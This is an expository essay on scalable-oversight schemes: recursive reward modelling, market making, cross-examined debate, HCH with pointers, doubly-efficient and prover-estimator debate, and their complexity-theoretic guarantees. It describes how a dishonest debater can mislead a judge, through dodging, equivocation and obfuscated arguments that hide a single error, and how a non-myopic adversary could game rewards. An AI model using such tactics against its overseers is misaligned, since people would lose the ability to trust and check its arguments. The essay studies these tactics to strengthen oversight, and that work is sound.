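Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, a network learns to predict a user's ratings, and an agent learns to produce outcomes with high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, the user trains an agent A₁ this way, then uses A₁ to help evaluate a more capable agent A₂, and so on. For example, a user training a novel-writing agent would be slow to read every novel, so assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The assistants' tasks have to be easier than writing the novel, and together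 they have to cover everything that matters, because the agent may do anything with an aspect nobody checks.

Leike and colleagues use the same analogy with alternating quantifiers that Irving and colleagues drew for debate. With two levels, A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, and the user evaluates both, so, as in debate, a fixed number of levels corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

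Hubinger gets a stronger result by choosing how H rates the answers. H works out its own answer with M's help, then rates M's answer by how close it is to its own. Only an exact match gets the top rating, so an optimal model again satisfies M(q) = H(q, M). Recursive reward modelling therefore accesses EXP by the cell-by-cell strategy. The same argument applies to *approval-based amplification*, where the model learns to maximise the approval of a human who can consult it.

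In this proof, H computes the whole answer before rating anything, so the proof doesn't use the main attraction of reward modelling, which is that judging an outcome can be easier than producing it. The proof also can't show whether the ratings people actually give would lead to good behaviour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, calls it "a very open question" whether the idealised tree for recursive reward modelling is aligned.

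### Market making

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposes training a model, M, to predict what a human will believe at the end of a discussion. An adversary sees M's prediction and looks for an argument that will change that prediction as much as possible. M updates its prediction, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. Developers then discard the adversary and use M to answer questions.

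Suppose M predicts a 70% chance that the human will call a bridge safe, and the adversary has a photograph of a crack that would lower this to 20%. The adversary is rewarded for producing the photograph. With enough training, M should anticipate the photograph and predict 20% from the start. Hubinger compares M's prediction to a market price. A trader could profit from any new argument that would change the price, so a stable price should mean that no such argument is left.

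To show that market making accesses EXP, we have H accept only arguments of a fixed form. In the example above, the adversary can argue that cell 3 contains S1 at time 6 because M predicts B1, 1 and 1 for cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 5. H checks that M makes these predictions and that the rule gives S1. If M is right about time 5, only the correct argument passes, so the adversary can exploit any wrong prediction about time 6.

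H must be able to consult M about other questions while reading an argument, which Hubinger's first version of the scheme didn't allow. Most of the scheme's power seems to come from this access rather than from the market. A commenter objected that M would at best learn what a person would think after reading the most relevant arguments, whereas a debate transcript of the same length could represent an exponentially larger tree.

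The adversary must also be *myopic*, meaning that it optimizes only its next reward. An adversary that planned ahead could withhold evidence and release it in pieces, swinging the prediction from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again. It would earn three rewards instead of one for the same evidence. Even a stable prediction is a prediction of belief, so if the most persuasive argument is false, M learns to predict the false conclusion.

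*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models, which act as traders and update a shared probability as they add evidence. The paper argues that this rewards truthful contributions, but the probability converges to the models' collective belief. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, and no trader would then profit by correcting them.

### Questioning a copy that has not seen the later debate

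Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the circuit protocol from the previous section "cross-examination". It works only if Alice's account is short enough to write down. Barnes and colleagues use the same term for a method that can hold a debater to an exponentially long account. In this method, Bob may question a copy of Alice saved earlier in the debate and show the judge its answers.

They introduced this method to deal with ambiguity. In one of their physics examples, a debater argues that when air escapes from a bubble inside an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "displacement" covers only the ice, it does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it covers the air as well, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater can switch meanings depending on which half of the argument is attacked. An earlier copy of the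 debater has to choose a meaning without knowing which half that will be.

The same idea extends debate to NEXP. Suppose a short program lists the clauses of a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, and Alice claims that some assignment satisfies them all. The assignment would take about 10³⁰ bits to write out. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name one clause and ask for the values of its three variables, but Alice could wait until he named it and then choose values that satisfy it.

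With cross-examination, Bob asks a separate copy of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for the value of each variable. The copies don't know which bracket he is checking or what he asks the others, so if they answer consistently, their answers form one fixed assignment. When the formula is unsatisfiable, that assignment makes at least one bracket false. Bob shows the judge the three answers for that bracket, and Alice loses.

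The unsatisfiable formula G from the first section is a small example. If the copies answer that x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, Bob points to the bracket (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z). If they change z to 1, he points to (¬y ∨ ¬z). When a formula is satisfiable, an honest Alice chooses a satisfying assignment in advance, so Bob has no false bracket to point to.

Alice could also have her copies answer at random. Barnes and colleagues let a debater repeat a question, perhaps ten times, and choose which answer to show the judge. Each variable has at least one value that comes up with probability one half or more. Giving every variable such a value breaks some bracket, and Bob needs only the answers for that bracket's three variables. With ten attempts per variable, he gets all three with probability at least (1 − 2⁻¹⁰)³, or about 99.7%.

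Bob still has to know which bracket to choose. Suppose Alice's copies share a secret assignment that breaks only one bracket in 10³⁰. Bob can't find that bracket by asking a few questions, so Alice will almost certainly win. Barnes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the debaters are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows.

They also worry that such a game has no equilibrium. A liar wants answers that its own copies will match but its opponent can't predict, even though the copies and the opponent are all the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move but can't secretly agree on it. Training on such a game might never converge.

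Complexity theorists had already studied the benefit of questioning provers separately. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time judge can check exactly the problems in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate.

### What a pointer adds

*Strong HCH* allows messages to contain *pointers*, which are references to stored text that can itself contain more pointers. A copy can then pass on an object far too large to read, and the next copy can open just the part it needs.

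With pointers, Hubinger's original strategy works for a tape of any length. Each question contains the machine's state, the symbol under the head and two pointers, one to the tape on each side. The copy opens one cell, carries out the step and passes on updated pointers. This takes the same small amount of work whether the tape has four cells or 10³⁰. Strong HCH therefore accesses R, the class of all decidable problems, including some that need far more than exponential time. Market making with pointers also accesses R, by a similar argument.

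The proof doesn't extend to undecidable problems. If a machine never stops, the chain of questions never ends, and M(q) = H(q, M) holds whether the model always answers "it stops" or always answers "it doesn't".

HCH could reach R without pointers if each copy's time limit grew with the length of the question it receives. The tape gains at most one cell per step, so every copy would have time to read its row. The EXP result for weak HCH therefore assumes that the length of the original question sets the time limit for every copy. This assumption is more realistic for people, because they don't read faster when a document is longer.

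Pointers require a new assumption, that stored text is exactly what its author wrote and that nobody can change it later. Software can guarantee this, but it can't guarantee that a copy that opens one cell will understand it without reading the rest. A cell of a tape is easy to understand on its own, but a paragraph in the middle of a legal contract may depend on definitions fifty pages earlier.

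### Does a larger class mean a better scheme?

| Scheme | Original list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unassisted human | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | R |
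| Market making with pointers | R | R |

The classes in this table are only lower bounds, so they don't rank the schemes. Three schemes moved from PSPACE to EXP within a week because someone found a better proof, although the schemes hadn't changed. Even the NEXP entry, for debate with cross-examination, is probably too low. The judge can swap the debaters' roles, so this scheme can also decide the complement of any NEXP problem, which puts it beyond NEXP unless NEXP equals coNEXP.

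The gap between debate and weak HCH arises because a debate has only polynomially many statements, while a chain of copies in weak HCH can be exponentially long. Simulating a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, for example, takes a chain with 2¹⁰⁰ links. If we limit the chains to polynomial length, weak HCH accesses exactly PSPACE, the same class as debate. It still reaches all of PSPACE because a copy can decide a formula game by asking two others what happens when the next variable is 0 and when it is 1, which takes a chain of only 100 links for 100 variables. It reaches nothing beyond PSPACE because the search that decides debates with polynomial memory also works for any tree of polynomial depth.

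Long chains also need many rounds of training. A comment on Christiano's post describes building HCH one level at a time, with a separate training process for each level, so developers can only approximate the infinite tree. In the six-step example, the first round of training would teach the model the answers about time 0, the next round those about time 1, and so on for seven rounds. A formula game with 100 variables would take 101 rounds, but a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 10³⁰, unless the model learned to skip ahead.

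A larger class also doesn't make a scheme more useful for ordinary work. One commenter on Hubinger's catalogue gives the example of estimating a wind turbine's aerodynamic efficiency. An AI system might do this with a clever new polynomial-time algorithm, in which case the problem was always in P and people just hadn't written the program. A scheme that helped a person check that program would be valuable even if it accessed nothing beyond P.

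### Objections to the proofs, and Hubinger's reply

Several commenters questioned the model of the human. As in the debate theorem, the model allows a different polynomial-time algorithm H for each problem, but real people have fixed limits. One commenter pointed out that a person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though satisfiability is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which takes only polynomial time.

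The same commenter found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, because they simulate Turing machines and nobody expects the schemes to work that way in practice. The debate proof narrows a disagreement to one checkable point, which is also the reason to hope that real debates will favour honesty. In the proofs for HCH, the copies follow one rule of a machine without needing to know what the computation is for. These proofs therefore give little evidence about whether a person could divide a question such as "Is this policy wise?" into parts that other people could answer separately.

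Another objection is that reaching a large class is a reason to doubt a scheme's safety argument. At their optimum, these schemes would solve problems outside P, but real computers can't solve large instances of such problems in general, so nobody can build the optimal models. The safety arguments are about those optimal models, so they don't show that the models developers can build are safe.

This objection assumes that P differs from PSPACE when applied to debate, as the commenter who raised it acknowledged. It needs no such assumption for the schemes that access EXP, because P is known to differ from EXP. The correction that moved weak HCH up the list therefore made the objection stronger.

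Hubinger replied that the proofs are "something like analogies" that indicate how powerful the schemes are in theory. He accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily counted against a scheme, since it only means that researchers need guarantees that still hold for models that aren't optimal. Another participant compared the proofs to convergence theorems in reinforcement learning, which assume unlimited data and computation but still give some reason to trust an algorithm.

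The reply is reasonable, but such guarantees may be hard to get for these schemes. Suppose M makes one mistake in the six-step example, answering that cell 3 contains a plain 0 at time 0, with no head. If M answers every other question as H would with M's help, it will report zeros everywhere and no head at any time, and conclude that the machine never stops. It satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) on 48 of the 49 questions but gets the main one wrong. With 10⁶⁰ questions, a single mistake of this kind could reverse the final answer, and training would almost certainly never reveal it. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next or whether training can correct them, for example by using several agents that look for each other's mistakes.

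A convergence theorem is more reassuring when the algorithm can get close to its limit with a realistic amount of computation. For an EXP-complete problem, no polynomial-time model can be right on every input, however long it trains. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* makes a related criticism of the original debate proposal, which assumes that the honest debater can simulate a computation for exponentially many steps. The paper's protocols aim to limit the work an honest debater must do.

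## Obfuscated arguments and doubly-efficient debate

The debate theorems assume that whenever a false claim has a winning reply, the opponent finds it. Researchers at OpenAI studied debate without this assumption by having people act as the debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, that defeats such arguments by making one debater write out every step. It works only if the full argument is short enough to write out.

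### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues began these debates in 2019 with questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that are confusing but need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The debaters knew more physics than the judges and had studied the problems closely. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

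At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These judges tended to rush, but the debates were also unreliable with clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the problem. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

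In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported how they had changed the rules in response to each tactic.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round is about one of them |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Switching between meanings of a word | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
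| Returning to the same question for ever | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Overstating probabilities | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities |

Debaters lose points each time they choose the topic, which favours a debater who knows where the error is. An honest debater can choose several times and recover the points by exposing the error, but a dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no error to find.

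The scoring rule handles cases where neither debater is certain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability won, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest debater does better on average.

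Some of the changes adapted the debates to human participants. A human debater can't be copied for cross-examination, so Barnes and Christiano suggested bringing in a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. They also required judges to answer all five questions on a reasoning test correctly, and to get at least one easy physics problem wrong so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

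### An error that nobody can find

None of these changes dealt with very large arguments. Under the rules, Alice's argument counted as correct if Bob couldn't point to an error in it. She could therefore win with an argument that Bob knew was wrong if he didn't know where the error was.

Barnes and Christiano use logic to show how a debater can hide an error this way. Suppose Alice has to defend a wrong answer, W. She picks a claim U that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

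$$U \qquad\text{and}\qquad U \Rightarrow W.$$

Alice makes two claims, U and U ⇒ W. The second means "if U, then W" and is false only when U is true and W is false. Since W is false, exactly one of Alice's claims is false. If U is true, the false claim is U ⇒ W, and otherwise it is U. Bob knows this but can't tell which claim to attack.

Alice can split each claim again. To defend U, she picks another unsettled claim, V, and argues that V ⇒ U and that (V ⇒ U) ⇒ U. If U is true, both of these are true. If U is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether V is true. Splitting U ⇒ W in the same way gives four claims in total, and each is equally likely to be the only false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so Bob has about a 0.1% chance of attacking the false one.

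In the physics debates, the unsettled claims sounded like parts of an expert's explanation. Alice would choose a claim that was probably true if her answer was right, and about equally likely to be true or false if her answer was wrong. She would then argue that the claim was true and that her answer followed from it. After many such choices, either she was defending something true or she had collected enough false assumptions to make the wrong answer easy to support. Barnes and Christiano call the result an *obfuscated argument*. As far as they could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics problem they were studying.

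Letting Bob win when nobody finds an error doesn't help, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument by saying that there must be an error somewhere. Random checks are a slow way to tell flawed arguments from correct ones. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 100 of them finds the error 10% of the time. Random checks do work for arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong, an idea that prover-estimator debate develops into a stability condition.

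The judge also can't reject arguments for being long and fragile, because honest ones can be too. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. Where it reached claims simple enough to judge, the two debaters differed by at most a few percentage points, with one saying 96% and the other nearly 100%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

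An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious, and the debaters could then argue about whether it is obfuscated. But the expert's reason might be that the approach looks messy to someone who has solved many physics problems. A debater can't easily break that kind of experience into steps that a judge can check.

The experimental evidence that obfuscated arguments work is fairly weak. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had not shown this robustly. They had constructed several such arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them reliably. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, and Barnes and Christiano report no win rates. So the experiments show that people can construct plausible obfuscated arguments about physics, but not how often such arguments would win.

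### Refuting a lie by factoring

A standard example from cryptography shows why the opponent may be unable to find the error. Let N be a 2,048-bit number that someone made by multiplying two large secret primes. Bob says N is composite, and Alice says it is prime.

Bob can support his answer with a fast test. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. The test shows this without revealing that 91 is 7 × 13. For a 2,048-bit number, it takes about 2,000 squarings, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. (Some composite numbers pass this simple test, so practical tests add further checks.)

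Alice divides the numbers from 2 to N − 1 into q intervals and claims for each one that it contains no prime factor of N. At most two of these claims are false, because N has only two prime factors. If q = 1,000,000 and Alice has chosen the boundaries so that no interval is a much better guess than the others, an interval that Bob picks at random contains a factor with probability at most two in a million. Bob can't search the intervals himself, because they contain more than 10⁶⁰⁰ numbers each on average.

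If Bob could always tell which claims were false, he could factor N. Alice would split the range in two, Bob would choose a half that contains a factor, and Alice would split that half again. After about 2,048 rounds, only a factor would be left. Refuting Alice reliably is therefore as hard as factoring. Nobody is known to be able to factor well-chosen numbers of this size, although nobody has proved it impossible.

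In this debate, Bob has a winning reply in every round, because at least one half of the disputed range contains a factor. The PSPACE theorem assumes he finds that reply. Giving him the same computing power as Alice doesn't help, since Alice doesn't know the factors either and doesn't need them to make her claims. By contrast, in the earlier debate about the number of primes up to 100, Bob could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's numbers was wrong.

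Barnes and Christiano don't think this lie would succeed. The proof that Bob's test works is short, so the judge could check all of it, and Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. Alice's failure to find an error would then support Bob much more strongly than his failure to find a factor would support her. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

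### What debaters with limited computation can settle

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust debate only for questions in *MA*. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use random bits. If the answer is yes, some certificate makes the checker accept with probability above 2/3, and if no, every certificate makes it accept with probability below 1/3. The earlier theorems, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, covered PSPACE and NEXP, which are probably much larger than MA.

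When Barnes and Christiano published their result, a reader suggested having each debater write out a complete argument in advance and letting the opponent quote from it, so that the honest debater could quote the unsupported step. The reply was that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but that it works only for arguments the debaters have time to write down.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved a theorem about this kind of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their debaters argue about a computation that includes human judgments, and the honest one needs only slightly more computation than working out the answer without a debate. The paper uses two provers because the classical single-prover theorems fail when a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle.

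### Writing out every step

In the model, the task is a program M that runs for T steps on an input x and outputs yes or no. At some steps, M queries the human-judgment oracle with a yes-or-no question of at most l bits. M can also be a list of instructions in ordinary language. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Searching for studies needs no human judgment, but leaving out those with clear methodological flaws does.

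The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle, but only the judge's queries have to be answered by an actual person, so the paper counts only those as human effort. A debater's query stands for an AI system's prediction of what people would say, which requires only computation.

Suppose Alice claims that M answers yes and Bob disputes it. If the human answers are fixed, the protocol has three steps:

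1. Alice writes out every step of M's run, including the human answers she predicts.
2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

This is the circuit protocol described earlier, with the steps of M in place of gates, and it works for the same reason. If Alice's record is false, Bob can find a wrong step by running M himself, comparing the two records and stopping at the first difference. This takes him about T steps even if Alice used exponential time to design her record.

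Alice could not use her argument about prime factors here, because a person cannot judge the step "This interval contains no factor of N". She would have to write out the divisions that support it, and trying every possible divisor up to the square root of N would take about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

The honest debater needs O(T log T) time and the judge needs O(l log T) time, with at most one human answer. The log T factor arises because specifying a position in the record takes about log₂ T bits. The judge's bound also assumes cross-examination, which in this paper includes letting the judge read only selected parts of the record. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use the older halving method. The judge then needs O(S log T) time, where S is the amount of memory M uses, and the other two bounds stay the same.

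Suppose a proper check of a long contract would take a million human judgments of one minute each, or about eight years of full-time work, and each question is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters. If we ignore constant factors and treat each judgment as one step, the honest debater needs about 20 million operations, the judge needs about 20,000, and human work falls to a single one-minute judgment. For an argument a thousand times longer, the debater needs about 30 billion operations and the judge about 30,000, but a person still makes only one judgment.

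The same method works when Alice has to propose a solution as well as defend it. She states her proposal first, and M becomes the procedure for checking it. For example, she might propose a plan for reviewing the caffeine studies and justify each part. The bounds are essentially the same, but they assume that an honest Alice already has a good proposal, which may take far more computation to find than to check.

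People take part only during training. When someone later uses the system, Alice and Bob still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points to an error.

### When human answers vary

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed, so a more realistic oracle gives random answers, as if each query went to a randomly chosen person. M then outputs yes with some probability, and Alice claims that this probability is at least 2/3.

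The 2018 method of Irving and colleagues fails for such computations because Alice can pick the random outcomes herself. The newer protocol has the debaters generate each outcome together:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next answer is yes, given the record so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
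3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. The answer is yes if the result is at most p, and no otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts that question to many people and decides for Bob if their answers differ too much from p.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides it.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed, and the copies give 0.62 and 0.75. The sum is 1.37, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.37. This is below 0.75, so the recorded answer is "flawed". If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is also uniformly random. An honest debater can therefore make every outcome fair, whatever number the opponent's copy gives.

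Alice can still misstate the probabilities. A poll will expose a large error, but she could shift every probability by an amount too small to detect. Over a long computation, these shifts might add up and change the answer. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that small changes in the human answers have a limited effect on the result. If O is the real oracle and O′ is any other, then

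$$\sup_x\bigl|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K\,\sup_z\bigl|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

The right-hand side is K times the largest change in the probability of a yes answer to any single question z. The left-hand side is the largest resulting change in the probability that M outputs yes.

The paper illustrates the condition by comparing an average with a parity. Suppose 1,000 people would all answer no, and Alice raises each person's probability of saying yes from 0 to 0.1%. If M queries one person at random, its probability of outputting yes rises by 0.1 percentage points, so K can be close to 1. If M queries all 1,000 and reports whether an odd number said yes, its probability of outputting yes rises from 0 to about 43%, so K has to be above 430. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors argue that a result this sensitive is hardly worth computing, since any real survey has errors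 as large as 0.1 percentage points. For a program that runs for T steps, K is at most about T.

With this condition, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The costs are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{honest debater's time:}&\quad O(K^2\,T\log T)\\ \text{judge's time:}&\quad O(K^2+l\log T)\\ \text{human answers:}&\quad O(K^2).\end{aligned}$$

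The proof uses an accuracy of 1/d, where d is 150K rounded up. If every probability Alice states is within 1/d of the truth, the debate runs M correctly with a slightly different oracle. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the probability of a yes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Bob makes his own estimate at every step, so if Alice misstates a probability by more than 1/d, he almost certainly notices. The judge's poll then almost certainly confirms the error. M is right with probability above 2/3, and the small errors leave the debate right with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this probability to about 99%.

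### How large the constant is

The number of human answers doesn't grow with T when K is fixed, but it starts out very large. The paper has the judge collect

$$r = 192\,d^2\ln 100$$

answers to the disputed question. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 20 million. In the caffeine example, 20 million people would have to say whether the same study is flawed. The judge accepts Alice's figure of 75% only if the share who say yes is within 1/(4d), or one sixth of a percentage point, and a poll this precise has to be huge. A sharper standard inequality would reduce it to about 3.3 million people.

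Without debaters, someone could run M by asking people every question, which takes at most T answers. With the paper's constants, debate therefore saves human effort only if M asks more than 20 million questions. For K = 10, the threshold is about 2 billion. In a million-step program with K = 1, the honest debater also has to sample about 80 million predicted answers at every step.

The proof doesn't try to minimise these figures. The paper also includes a version of the theorem checked in Lean, with somewhat different constants, and recommends trusting those if in doubt. Still, in the often-quoted result that debate needs only a constant amount of human judgment, the constant is one answer when human judgments are fixed and possibly millions when they vary.

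### Human errors and honest debaters

Both versions guarantee the answer that M would give if people answered its questions. If people consistently overlook a certain kind of flaw in studies, M will include the flawed studies, and an honest debater will defend that result. The paper covers random disagreement but leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately, and leaves open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

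*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't require equal ability, since the opponent can be far more powerful as long as the honest debater can run M. The guarantee does require one debater to follow the honest strategy, so it doesn't cover a debate in which both lie.

### The cost of writing everything down

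The theorem applies only if the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. Such an argument should exist for anything an AI system can work out efficiently, if human judgment is a computation and any computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But as the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, even a polynomial slowdown can make the argument far too long to write.

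For example, a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To justify the rule, Alice could state how often it was right in each half of the training data and let Bob challenge one half. But as Barnes told Filan, debaters are unlikely to remember such figures. Writing out the full justification could require going through the entire dataset, even if applying the rule takes only a moment.

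A recursive debate seems to offer a way around this. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which only an AI system can judge, and explaining any one step to a person takes another 1,000 steps, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, and Bob picks one. She explains only that step, and Bob picks a line of the explanation for the judge to check. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels, she would write 5,000 instead of 10¹⁵.

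This works only if Bob knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents the debaters' expertise as a second oracle, which can answer yes, no or "I don't know". Alice can build her argument from questions that this oracle answers with "I don't know", claim that it gave a definite answer to each, and be wrong about only one. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps to find the error, so the debate again takes a million steps. Alice's claims about the intervals have this form, with one question for each interval.

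The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, he could secretly choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy guesses, it will sometimes be wrong, and Bob can then continue the debate with a question he can settle.

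For this test to work, Bob must produce problems with known solutions that Alice can't tell apart from the real ones. He can do this for factoring, but not for every hard problem. For example, it is infeasible to work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that gives it. Bob can still make a solved problem by choosing an input and asking Alice to find one that gives the same output, but if every problem must use the same fixed output, he can't produce even one solved example.

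A reader raised the further difficulty that the copy could answer "I don't know". To count this against Alice, the judge would need a reason to think that the test problem is about as hard as the original. The reply was that nobody knew how to state such an assumption in a useful form, or how to make this protocol work.

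## Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate fails when Bob knows that Alice's argument contains an error but can't tell which subclaim is false. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which he doesn't need to identify the false subclaim. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and Alice, the *prover*, has to say where his probabilities are wrong. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't exploit Bob's uncertainty about it.

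Their post summarises a longer paper, which they revised in July 2026. The revision corrects an error in the definition of stability, which the first version's main theorem relied on. Under the corrected theorem, the debate still rewards honesty, but the size of the reward depends heavily on how fragile the honest argument is.

### The rules, round by round

Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability p that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer. Each round then has five steps:

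1. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A simple rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as "all of them" or "most of them", determines whether the claim is true.
3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim. His estimates can depend on one another, so he can say, for example, that exactly one subclaim is false but that it could be any of them.
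4. A trusted random source draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's estimates, and the rule turns these answers into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains the difference between the verdict and p if it lies in the direction she predicted, and loses it if it lies in the other direction. If she said "about right", nothing changes hands.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the new claim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

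After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains or loses the difference between that judgment and Bob's probability, again according to the direction she predicted, and Bob loses whatever she gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in every round, so the human judgment affects the payoffs most.

Step 4 checks Bob's estimates for consistency without involving a person. If Bob gives a claim a 10% chance but his estimates for the subclaims imply that the claim is certainly true, Alice gains by saying that 10% is too low. So if Bob lies about the main claim, he must either contradict himself later or keep lying until a person judges a subclaim.

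### How stability limits the spread of errors

Bob has another option, which is to spread his lie so thinly over the subclaims that he is almost right about each one. Whether this works depends on the argument. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and f the rule that combines them. Replace z by random answers Z, each wrong with probability at most ε. The argument has *stability parameter* ρ if, for every ε and every such Z,

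$$\Pr[f(Z)\neq f(z)]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If ρ is small, small error rates in the subclaims can have little effect on the main claim, however the errors are correlated.

The first version of the paper required ρ to be below 1, so that the claim would be more reliable than its least reliable subclaim. The 2025 post illustrates this with an argument in which 90% confidence in every subclaim gives 95% confidence in the claim. That can happen if the errors are independent. But suppose some set of errors would overturn the claim, and Bob's estimates make all of them occur together 10% of the time. The claim is then wrong 10% of the time too. So once we allow correlated errors, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose verdict depends on the subclaims.

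As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains, stability is equivalent to a quantity that complexity theorists already used, *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set B of subclaims sensitive if reversing all the answers in B would change the verdict. Give each sensitive set a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the sets containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible sum of all the weights is ρ:

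$$\rho=\max\sum_B w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

These weights describe Bob's best way to spread a lie across the subclaims. If all the errors in each B occur together with probability εw_B, each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, but the verdict is wrong with probability ρε.

For example, suppose we say that critics liked a film if at least two of three reviews are favourable, and that all three are. Reversing any two answers changes the verdict. There are three such pairs, and each review belongs to two of them, so we can give each pair a weight of ½. That makes ρ = 1.5, and no other choice of weights gives a larger ρ. If Bob misjudges each review 10% of the time, the verdict is wrong at most 15% of the time.

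### Why a conjunction saves nothing

An argument is a *conjunction* if the claim is true only when all its subclaims are. A mathematical proof has this form, since one wrong step invalidates it. If all q subclaims are true, reversing any single answer changes the verdict, so each subclaim alone is a sensitive set and can have weight 1, for a total of q. The total can't be higher, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the q individual chances. A true conjunction of q subclaims therefore has ρ = q.

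With 1,000 true subclaims, Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent with his lie that the main claim is false, yet he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on each subclaim.

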